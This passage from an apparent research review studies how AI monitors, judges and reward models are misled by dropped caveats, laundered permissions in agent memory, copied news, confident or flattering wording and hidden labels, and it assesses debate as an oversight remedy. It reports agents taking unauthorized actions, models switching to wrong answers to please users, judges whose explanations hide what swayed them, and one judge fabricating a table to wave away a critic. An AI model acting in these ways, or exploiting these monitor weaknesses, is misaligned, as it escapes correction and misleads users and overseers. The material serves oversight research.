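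Even with a better summariser, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept the words expressing doubt in 98% of cases, two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the permission as the main point and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Hu also tried adding an "unverified" tag to the end of 15 notes that had lost their caveats. Approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but stayed between 41% and 69%.

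As a remedy, Hu told six monitors that permission counts only if someone has verified it. Dropping the mark then no longer raised approval for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it raised approval more than before for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing most harmless requests, even when the note said that someone had verified the permission. Hu recommends storing the status as separate data attached to the claim, but summaries can lose this data too. One summariser kept it more than 80% of the time and another only 10%.

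### Permission that an agent's memory creates

Two further studies looked at agents that have to decide whether their own stored notes permit an action, although these agents are not judges.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other from a source that could not authorize the agent's later action. For example, the user might say that she lives in Seattle, or a third party might report it. Only the user's statement should allow the agent to change her address in a profile.

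Seven models each wrote memory notes from these histories under seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the claims from unsuitable sources. The rate ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a capable model did not necessarily take careful notes. These figures understate the problem because the models left most claims from unsuitable sources out of their notes. About two thirds of the claims they kept gained authority.

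When the models had to keep the claim, 55.8% of their notes gave it too much authority. That fell to 9.9% when the instruction also told them to record who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it. This instruction may have worked where Hu's failed because the note-writer can still see the source, while the monitor has only the notes.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents notes that stated the claim without its source. The agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases.

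*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies permissions that change over time. In one case, a manager lets an employee buy lunches and coffee from a supplier, then later limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing system that does not control permissions still lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". A model maintains the agent's memory, and it copies that category into the permission. The agent then orders refreshments that nobody has approved.

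When models updated a structured memory step by step, they created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. Once a false permission was in memory, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Correcting only the memory reduced unauthorized actions to 1 in 390 trials. The agents' decisions were therefore consistent with what they could see, and replacing one agent with another changed the rate of unauthorized actions by less than a percentage point.

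The gap between 99% and 50% may come from how the notes express permission. The notes in the study by Cerruti and colleagues explicitly recorded who could do what, while those in the other study were ordinary sentences from which the agent had to infer whether the action was allowed.

An agent's past behaviour can also end up recorded as permission. When Cerruti and colleagues added the agent's log of past decisions to the material used to build its memory, the memory-keeping models created 171 permission records that cited only the log, so the agent's own earlier behaviour was their only support. In a comparison using neutral log entries, the models created four such records.

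### Copied reports as confirmation

News offers another kind of apparent evidence, since many newspapers may print the same agency story. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. It then tested whether judges count copies as separate confirmations.

In one experiment, four judges had to say whether each of 80 claims was true or false. The claims were false statements about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". When the prompt included no news reports, no judge accepted more than 1% of the claims. The judges accepted far more when it included reports from invented newspapers.

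| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they could not tell from the reports which were true.

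Copies should add very little. Let r be how many times likelier a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then k independent reports give

odds after = odds before × rᵏ.

If r is 5 and the claim starts at odds of 1 to 20, one report raises its probability to 20% and three independent reports raise it to 86%. Three copies of one report leave it at 20%, unless newspapers copy true stories more readily than false ones.

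Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated the copies much more like independent reports, and telling them that the copies shared one source made no significant difference. But more copies didn't always raise acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4 with ten copies. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same newspaper.

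Gemini 2.5 Pro gave too much weight to the note about the shared source. It accepted 64% of the claims when given one unlabelled report, but none when given three copies that the note described as one source. It also rejected all the true claims in that condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted claims 93% of the time when given a single report from an unknown newspaper, so extra copies could raise that rate only slightly.

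These judges had to answer true or false. Metales and colleagues also let them answer "unsure", and report the results for two of them. With one report, phi4 accepted 33% of the claims and was unsure about the rest. With three copies of the report, it accepted 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% with one report and 59% with three copies. So the "unsure" option made Gemini more careful about a single report, but copies still led it to approve many claims it had been unsure about.

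A more reliable remedy was to remove the copies before the judge saw them. In a simulated stream of news, showing only one report from each group of detected copies lowered the four judges' acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 points, and lowered their acceptance of truths by at most about four points. It did not help when two sources agreed on a lie and wrote separate reports.

### Reassurance gets less checking than alarm

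The additions described so far mostly made judges more lenient, but most of them also supported the claim. Testing whether judges lean towards approval requires misleading material both for and against a claim. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports such a test on models that look for security flaws in computer code.

One experiment used pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, and attached notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that a check in the repaired code was missing. The model had the code, so it could verify both kinds of note.

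Models found a smaller share of real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations, by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model looked for the check and found it. In a second round with seven new models, false assurances again moved verdicts more than false alarms did, by an average of 16 points. At least in this task, judges seem more willing to accept an assurance that all is well than a warning that something is wrong.

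In most of their tests of judges with tools, Brown and colleagues found that a false report of failure was more persuasive than a false report of success, the opposite of Liu and Gao's result. An important difference is that Liu and Gao's alarms named a particular check, which the model could find in the code. The supposed expert in Brown and colleagues' study named no fault, so the judge had nothing specific to disprove.

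Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which notes failed, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. The best instruction Liu and Gao tried raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain did not recur on new code.

### What a claim needs to win approval

One explanation for many of these results is that judges may differ widely in how they treat a bare claim, but become much more likely to approve a claim when it comes with something that resembles a source. Both Gemini models, for example, went from accepting about 1% of claims about invented people to more than 60% after a single report. The results for the silent record and for all eleven of Hu's monitors also fit this explanation.

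The judges may not be responding to a source, though. Hu's bare note, with nobody named, earned more approval than the version that named the agent making the claim. Famous names didn't help in the news experiment either. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims when the three copies came from Reuters, AP and BBC News than when they came from unknown newspapers. The persuasive additions, such as "in force," "this action is authorized" and three newspapers printing the same sentence, make the question look settled. "No replacement recorded" makes it look settled only to a reader who assumes that the record is complete.

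Extra text does not make judges lenient unless it also appears to support the claim. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge the source for a different question made it raise more false alarms, and so did adding a correct human-written summary.

Stronger judges did better in some of these experiments, mainly because they responded to labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 recovered their catches when they were told that the record had gaps, while Gemma mostly did not. But with the unlabelled record, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more catches than any other judge. Strong judges seem able to discount weak evidence, but someone earlier in the process has to know that it is weak and tell them.

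The explanation fails for models that approve with no supporting claim, and approval by default remains the better description of them. Mistral-7B approved 92% of Hu's risky actions when nothing suggested that anyone had permitted them, and GPT-4o-mini approved 77%. GPT-4.1 called nearly all of the hotel reviews truthful when asked a neutral question.

The difference may be partly due to how plausible the claim is on its own. Many of Hu's risky actions look like routine office work, and most hotel reviews sound as if a guest wrote them. But a stranger could have been born in any of thousands of cities, so "false" is the best guess about Ta Tasken and Lima even for a judge with no caution. The near-total rejection of claims about invented people therefore can't show that judges are wary of unsupported claims in general. Testing for that wariness would take an experiment that uses the same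 judges throughout and varies the claim's plausibility separately from the material presented with it.

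## Whether confident or authoritative wording earns approval

Phrases like "in force" and "this action is authorized" add a claim, but they also sound final. Researchers test how much sounding final matters by rewording an output without changing its content.

Studies of wording have to separate three effects. Suppose a judge must rule on an answer that dates a treaty to 1648. If the user has said she thinks it was 1648, the judge may approve the answer because it agrees with her, which is sycophancy. If the answer cites a history book, the judge may defer to the book's authority. If the answer is "undoubtedly 1648", the judge may respond to the confident wording. One sentence can produce all three effects, for instance when a user writes that she is a historian and has no doubt about the date.

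### Changing the wording and keeping the content

In the basic method of *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge picks the better of two answers, then picks again after a language model has altered one of them, for example by adding an invented book citation to the worse answer. The judge also compares the original pair a second time, because some verdicts change by chance. If the citation has an effect, more verdicts change when it is added than when the original pair is repeated.

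*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses notes that attribute the same wrong answer either to "a verified expert source" or to a user who writes "I am an expert in this topic, and I am pretty sure". These notes differ in both who is speaking and how sure the speaker sounds. To separate these effects, the paper adds a pair of notes that quote the same statement and differ only in how they describe the speaker. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varies who will see the answer, because a model that agrees with a user only to please her should answer differently when she can't see the reply.

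### Assertive, authoritative and flattering answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested all three effects with their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one, then had a language model rewrite both, adding the feature under test to the worse answer and weakening or removing it in the better one. The table shows the share of each judge's originally correct choices that became wrong. The last two judges are reward models.

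| Judge | Citations or authorities | Assertive wording | Agreement or flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 6.3% | 20.7% | 19.8% |

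For most of these judges, citations had the smallest effect and flattery had the largest. Both reward models were about 83% accurate on the original answers, but assertive wording misled one more than three times as often as the other.

Any rewriting can change a close verdict, and the rates in the table include such changes. Across all twelve features that Zhou and colleagues tested, rewriting turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices into wrong ones and 291 of its wrong choices into correct ones. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 1,087 and 118. So the features clearly misled the older model, while most of the changes in Claude's verdicts cancelled out.

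However, the selection of pairs may hide part of the effect. Zhou and colleagues discarded rewritten pairs if Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice no longer matched the human preference. They wanted to remove rewrites that had changed which answer was better, but this filter would also remove the most persuasive rewrites.

### Crediting an expert

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured approval directly by asking judges whether single programs were correct. They removed all comments from 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs, then added a one-line comment that had no effect on what the program did. One program was supposed to count the prime numbers up to 300 but always printed 0. A judge rejected it at first, then approved it when a comment credited the code to an expert.

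That case is not typical. The table gives the average change in approval, in percentage points, for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B on programs in four languages.

| Added comment | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +15.0 | +15.3 |
| Written by an expert | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Written by a beginner | −5.4 | −4.3 |

Only GPT-4o approved more incorrect programs in every language when a comment credited an expert, and the increase was at most 4.3 points. The comment "correct code", which credited nobody, raised approval much more. On Python programs, it raised Llama's approval of correct programs from 49% to 83% and of incorrect ones from 17% to 42%. Llama's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones (d′) stayed near 1, but its bias (c) moved from +0.5, which favors rejection, to −0.4, which favors approval. Hu's monitors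 behaved similarly when the word "unverified" was removed from a note, so that it said only that somebody had authorized the action.

Brown and colleagues also varied the source and certainty of the note that named the errors in their test of how Claude Sonnet lists the errors in failed runs. The note had the largest effect when it came from a domain expert and the smallest when it came from another AI judge. The effect also shrank steadily as the wording weakened from "definitely" to "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a filler note of the same length.

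An expert's name may therefore add weight to a claim but have little effect on its own. This would explain why the comment about the expert, which didn't say that the code was correct, did so little. Tests on question-answering models fit this explanation. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models mathematical, legal and medical questions along with someone's endorsement of an answer. Wrong endorsements misled the models more when the endorser claimed more expertise, and they also made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

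Invented citations may now make AI judges less likely to choose an answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated the tests by Ye and colleagues on seven language models and eight decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option. A typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and fell to 41% when the better answer had one. The five language models from 2026 also tended to choose the better answer less often when it had an invented citation.

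Some of the citations were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them. But if a test had added citations only to worse answers, this distrust would have made the judges look more accurate. The same five language models largely ignored claims that most people preferred an answer or that a famous model had written it.

### Labels that the explanations leave out

Judges often explain their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether these explanations reveal the influence of a label, using 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence about the origin or age of each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", then swapped the labels. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to pick a winner and give a short reason.

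GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited that answer to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% after the swap. On the stories, Gemini chose the first one 83% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model, and 61% after the swap. Many of the other differences were between three and seven points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

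The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label. A recent date can be a fair reason to prefer a factual answer, because knowledge changes, but a judge that preferred an answer on those grounds should have been able to give that reason.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same pattern with more models and more kinds of label, including age and education, though its judges sometimes mentioned the labels. On factual questions, labels changed 18% of verdicts on average, and judges mentioned them in about 10% of their explanations. On stories, labels changed 23% of verdicts, and judges mentioned them in 2% of explanations. Qwen3-235B was an exception in one test, where it mentioned the label in 76% of its explanations. Most other judges' explanations would not reveal the effect to a reader. The same was true of the judges that became more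 lenient when a prompt mentioned consequences but never mentioned those consequences in their explanations.

### How reward models learn from preferences

A reward model is usually a language model whose text output has been replaced by a single number, the reward. To train one, a company shows people two answers to the same request and records which one they prefer. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the standard way to turn these choices into rewards. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

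P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer A in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of p:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be right, but one is hedged and the other sounds certain. If raters prefer the certain one 65% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will score it higher by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. Training a chatbot on those scores then encourages it to drop its hedges.

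Whether this bonus outweighs the truth depends on how well the raters can check. Imagine that raters prefer a right answer to an equally confident wrong one 80% of the time. Being right is then worth ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, and a hedged right answer still beats a certain wrong one by 0.77. If the raters can rarely check the facts and pick the right answer only 60% of the time, being right is worth just 0.41. The certain wrong answer now scores 0.21 higher than the hedged right one. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up.)

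*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that confident wording earns approval in practice, because raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty and often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. The paper reports no new measurements.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features to describe pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. All else being equal, raters somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also preferred truthful answers.

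*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question using three sets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set built to capture diverse values. Raters often had good reason to prefer agreement, because the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points. A language model labelled the claims and answers, and its labels matched human ones about 92% of the time.

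### Whether reward models still penalise hedging

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured answers that stated high confidence, regardless of how good the answers were. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, on four sets of questions about mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

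A reward model that can identify a right answer should rank the unhedged version above the hedged one. It should also rank any right answer above any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one. The reward models often failed to do this. Hedging the right answer reduced the share of questions on which they ranked it above an unhedged wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models, ranked the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it ranked the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time.

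Zhou and colleagues found this same Skywork model hard to mislead with assertive wording. Answer length may explain the difference. Fein and colleagues' answers are one sentence long, so the hedge makes up much of the text, while a few assertive words may have little effect in a long answer. Reward models may also respond more to doubt than to emphasis.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging without retraining the reward models. They averaged a model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference, and removed the component along that difference before the model computed its reward. Hedging then changed accuracy by less than four points for every model, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

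The same approach did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured agreement on 24% to 63% of questions, even though they had ranked the right answer highest without the suggestion. Weakening this tendency also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

### Whether wording matters more when the judge cannot check

If wording takes the place of evidence, it should affect verdicts more when the judge can't check a claim than when it can. But a judge that gives wording the same weight in both cases would also show this pattern. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.62 to the log-odds a judge assigns to a claim. A judge that can't check the claim and thinks it 50% likely to be true moves to 65%, which may turn a rejection into an approval. A judge that has seen strong evidence against the claim and thinks it 5% likely moves to about 9% and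 still rejects it.

Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models were generally easier to sway when they were less confident. In most of their tests, changing the wording or context reversed 30% of the verdicts in which the model had given its choice a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. However, an emotional tone, or an invented citation added to the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts.

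Agreement with users also increases with uncertainty, at least in models that answer questions. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions up to 100 times each and counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. After the model had answered, a user suggested a different, incorrect option. On economics questions, models switched to that option in 10.1% of cases when they had been certain and in 37.6% when they had not. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 29.0% and 39.6%. Uncertainty therefore explains part of the switching, but these models often switched even when they had seemed certain.

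Fein and colleagues come closest to making the comparison for confident wording. They split the questions by whether a reward model had ranked the right answer above the wrong one. For each group, the table shows how often each model preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged one, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Ranked the answers correctly | Ranked them incorrectly |
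|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96.6% | 91.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 98.8% | 90.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| DeBERTa | 69.8% | 54.0% |

The reward models' preference for direct wording was slightly weaker where they ranked the answers wrongly. If wording made up for missing knowledge, one would expect the preference to be stronger there. Most of the models seem to score hedged answers lower almost regardless of whether they have the relevant knowledge. But a wrong ranking doesn't show that a model couldn't check the answer, since it may strongly favor a false one. The shares of comparisons won by direct wording are also so close to 100% that they could hide differences in the size of the reward gap.

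Human raters' preference for agreement shows a similar pattern. In the HH-RLHF comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, this preference was 15.1 points when users made valid claims about their own actions or work, and 8.6 points when nobody could verify such claims. It was also smaller for unverifiable claims in the other two sets of comparisons.

The evidence on judges themselves is less direct. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labels changed more verdicts on stories, which have no fact to check, than on factual questions. But in the earlier study by Marioriyad and colleagues, labels giving a text's age had a larger effect on the factual questions. Brown and colleagues suspect that false hints work better on tasks that are harder to verify, but they did not measure that difficulty. When Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before ruling on Python programs,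 the comment "correct code" raised false approvals by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 without that instruction. The comment raised approval of correct programs by about eight points in both cases.

No published experiment appears to have shown the same judge the same claims with and without the evidence while also varying how confident the claims sound. Researchers could do this by writing a hedged and a confident version of each of the 1,100 claims that Kumar and colleagues showed to judges with and without a document. They could then test whether judges still favor the confident version when they have the document.

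## Whether an opponent or critic prevents false approvals

In many of the experiments so far, the judge saw only material that favoured the claim. An obvious remedy is to add a second model that looks for faults in the first model's answer. Researchers test this as part of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check. They mostly compare two set-ups.

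In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. *Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second model that argues for the opposing answer.

Debate should help because each debater has an opponent that gains by exposing its lies. It can also leave the judge with less to check. If one debater says that a lease lets the tenant leave early and the other says that clause 12 forbids it, the judge only has to read clause 12. A consultant has no such opponent, so if training rewards it for winning approval, it learns to be persuasive whether or not it is right.

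### Early experiments with hidden and visible evidence

Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had the story and could quote from it, and software confirmed that the quotes were genuine. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%.

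Much of that gain could have come from the quotes, which gave the judges evidence they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks, such as mathematics and logic, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. There, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped most judges, but letting them read the article helped more.

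Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. When consultants chose their own answers, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong ones. When a model faced an opponent, its wrong answers were much less likely to win and its right answers slightly less likely.

### A critic that is free to agree

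*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate in which no model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. A *proposer* solves a problem and defends its solution. A *critic*, a second copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is right.

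The researchers used 976 programming problems, whose solutions can be checked with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid that is exactly right. They compared debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the solution. The percentages below are calculated from their published error rates. The Gemini and Opus models worked on the puzzles and the others on the programming problems.

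| Judge (debaters) | Wrong approved: solution only | Wrong approved: consultancy | Wrong approved: debate | Right rejected: solution only | Right rejected: consultancy | Right rejected: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (Qwen3.5-122B) | 65% | 61% | 33% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36% | 49% | 22% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 (Opus 4.6) | 40% | 70% | 47% | 35% | 4% | 1% |
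| gpt-oss-20B (gpt-oss-120B) | 40% | 42% | 42% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B (Qwen3.5-35B) | 32% | 38% | 43% | 21% | 16% | 12% |

(Qwen3-4B judged a larger set of problems in consultancy, so its figures there are approximate.)

For the first three judges, false approvals were 23 to 28 points lower in debate than in consultancy, and false rejections stayed rare. Their scores rose by 14 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. The other two judges showed no measurable improvement.

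The comparison with consultancy overstates the critic's benefit, though. Opus 4.5 falsely approved 40% of the time when it saw the solution alone and 70% when it also saw the proposer's defence, and adding a critic lowered the rate only to 47%. Compared with seeing the solution alone, the debate helped Opus 4.5 only by almost eliminating its rejections of right solutions. A company that currently shows its judge only the answer might therefore see no fall in false approvals after adding a debate.

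Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the three successful judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant, which solved the problem separately and defended its own solution, did not significantly help Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B worse. So extra argument was not enough, and the judges needed a critic to look for faults.

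### What the critic and the judge each have to do

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes a program meant to build a tree, a branching diagram of n connected points. Each point has a count, the number of points in the branch that starts there, including itself, and the counts must add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. After a critic pointed out the lower limit, the judge checked again using three points and a total of 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

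The critic can help like this only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that did not predict which judges would gain. The predictor was whether the critic classified solutions more accurately than the judge did when it saw only the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than its judge, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was less than one point more accurate than its judge.

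Because these critics could agree with a solution, an objection was informative even before anyone checked it. The Qwen3.5-122B critic objected to about 73% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule, its objection makes the odds that a solution is wrong about 15 times higher, which raises the probability from 26% to 85%. The critic for Qwen3-4B objected to 63% of the wrong solutions and 16% of the right ones, so its objection makes the odds only about 4 times higher.

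The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The three successful judges had done so in 88% to 100% of the sampled verdicts in consultancy and 91% to 100% in debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table that falsely showed the program handling zero as a special case, then approved the program with 99% confidence.

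Both conditions failed for the same two judges, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more, and five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. The successful judges scored within three points of their critics, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well on these tasks as asking the judge. That would be risky with a critic that might deceive, but these critics had no evident reason to.

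The size of the gain also depended on the judge and its prompt. The original prompt instructed judges to distrust the proposer's defence and construct their own tests. Without those instructions, Qwen3.5-35B did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the stronger Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the gain was 3.3 points under the original prompt and 1.9 under the simpler one, which could be chance.

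A faulty answer key can make debate look worse than it is. In earlier work on a different programming benchmark, the same research group found that debate raised false approvals from 30% to 90%, and traced the increase to errors in the benchmark. One problem required a series of dates with both ends included, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but its test accepted only nine. A judge that approved a program producing ten dates was therefore counted as wrong.

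### When a few fact checks make the judge worse

When neither debater seems reliable, a judge could check some facts itself. One experiment tested this with three invented continents, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened one country's economy. One copy defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge never saw the descriptions, but it could query another model about whether they supported particular statements. That model was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

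The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, over 318 debates in each case.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did best with no checks. The larger judge made no errors in 39 debates when it had 20 checks, so the harm seems to come from making only a few checks.

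In about 60% of the errors that checking introduced for the larger judge, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker answered "no". For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said that the party had paid and did not mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed". A better fact-checker would prevent many of these errors.

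An opponent or critic would not prevent the mistake behind about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. That judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, confirmed it, and then trusted the debater's conclusion. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar concern about debate in general, that a judge may verify a true statement and still accept a debater's preferred interpretation of the evidence.

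The experiment used one family of models, and some of the smaller judge's increases could be due to chance. It is surprising that the larger judge succeeded without any checks, since it knew nothing about the continents. It may have succeeded because the wrong answers were hard to defend.

### People who defer when they do not know

Human judges may use a debate better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker AI judges did not correct themselves. The researcher quoted earlier reported that weaker models can also fail to suspect a debater of lying. But people tend to trust a system that is usually right.

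In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of this habit in data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. People in that experiment who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, however, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. People may also have sent more messages when the questions were harder. The pattern did not appear for questions about stories too long for people to read in full in the time they had.

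The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Let k be the share of questions that a person can answer correctly, and m the model's accuracy on those questions. If the person accepts the model's answer to everything else, she beats the model alone by

k × (1 − m).

Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. A model that gets 30 of those 40 right, and 45 of the other 60, scores 75 alone and 85 with her help, because she corrects its ten errors on the questions she knows. A better model that gets all 40 right, and 50 of the other 60, scores 90 with or without her, and she approves all ten of its errors. On the questions she can't answer, she approves right and wrong answers alike, so her discrimination there is zero with either model. She seemed useful with the first model only because it missed questions she could answer.

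Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that most participants could not answer, and in both experiments the model answered 75% of them correctly. In one, 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 before answering, and half first read an argument for each of the two possible answers. Those who saw no arguments were right 69% of the time, which was worse than always accepting the model's answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time. This was not significantly better overall, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

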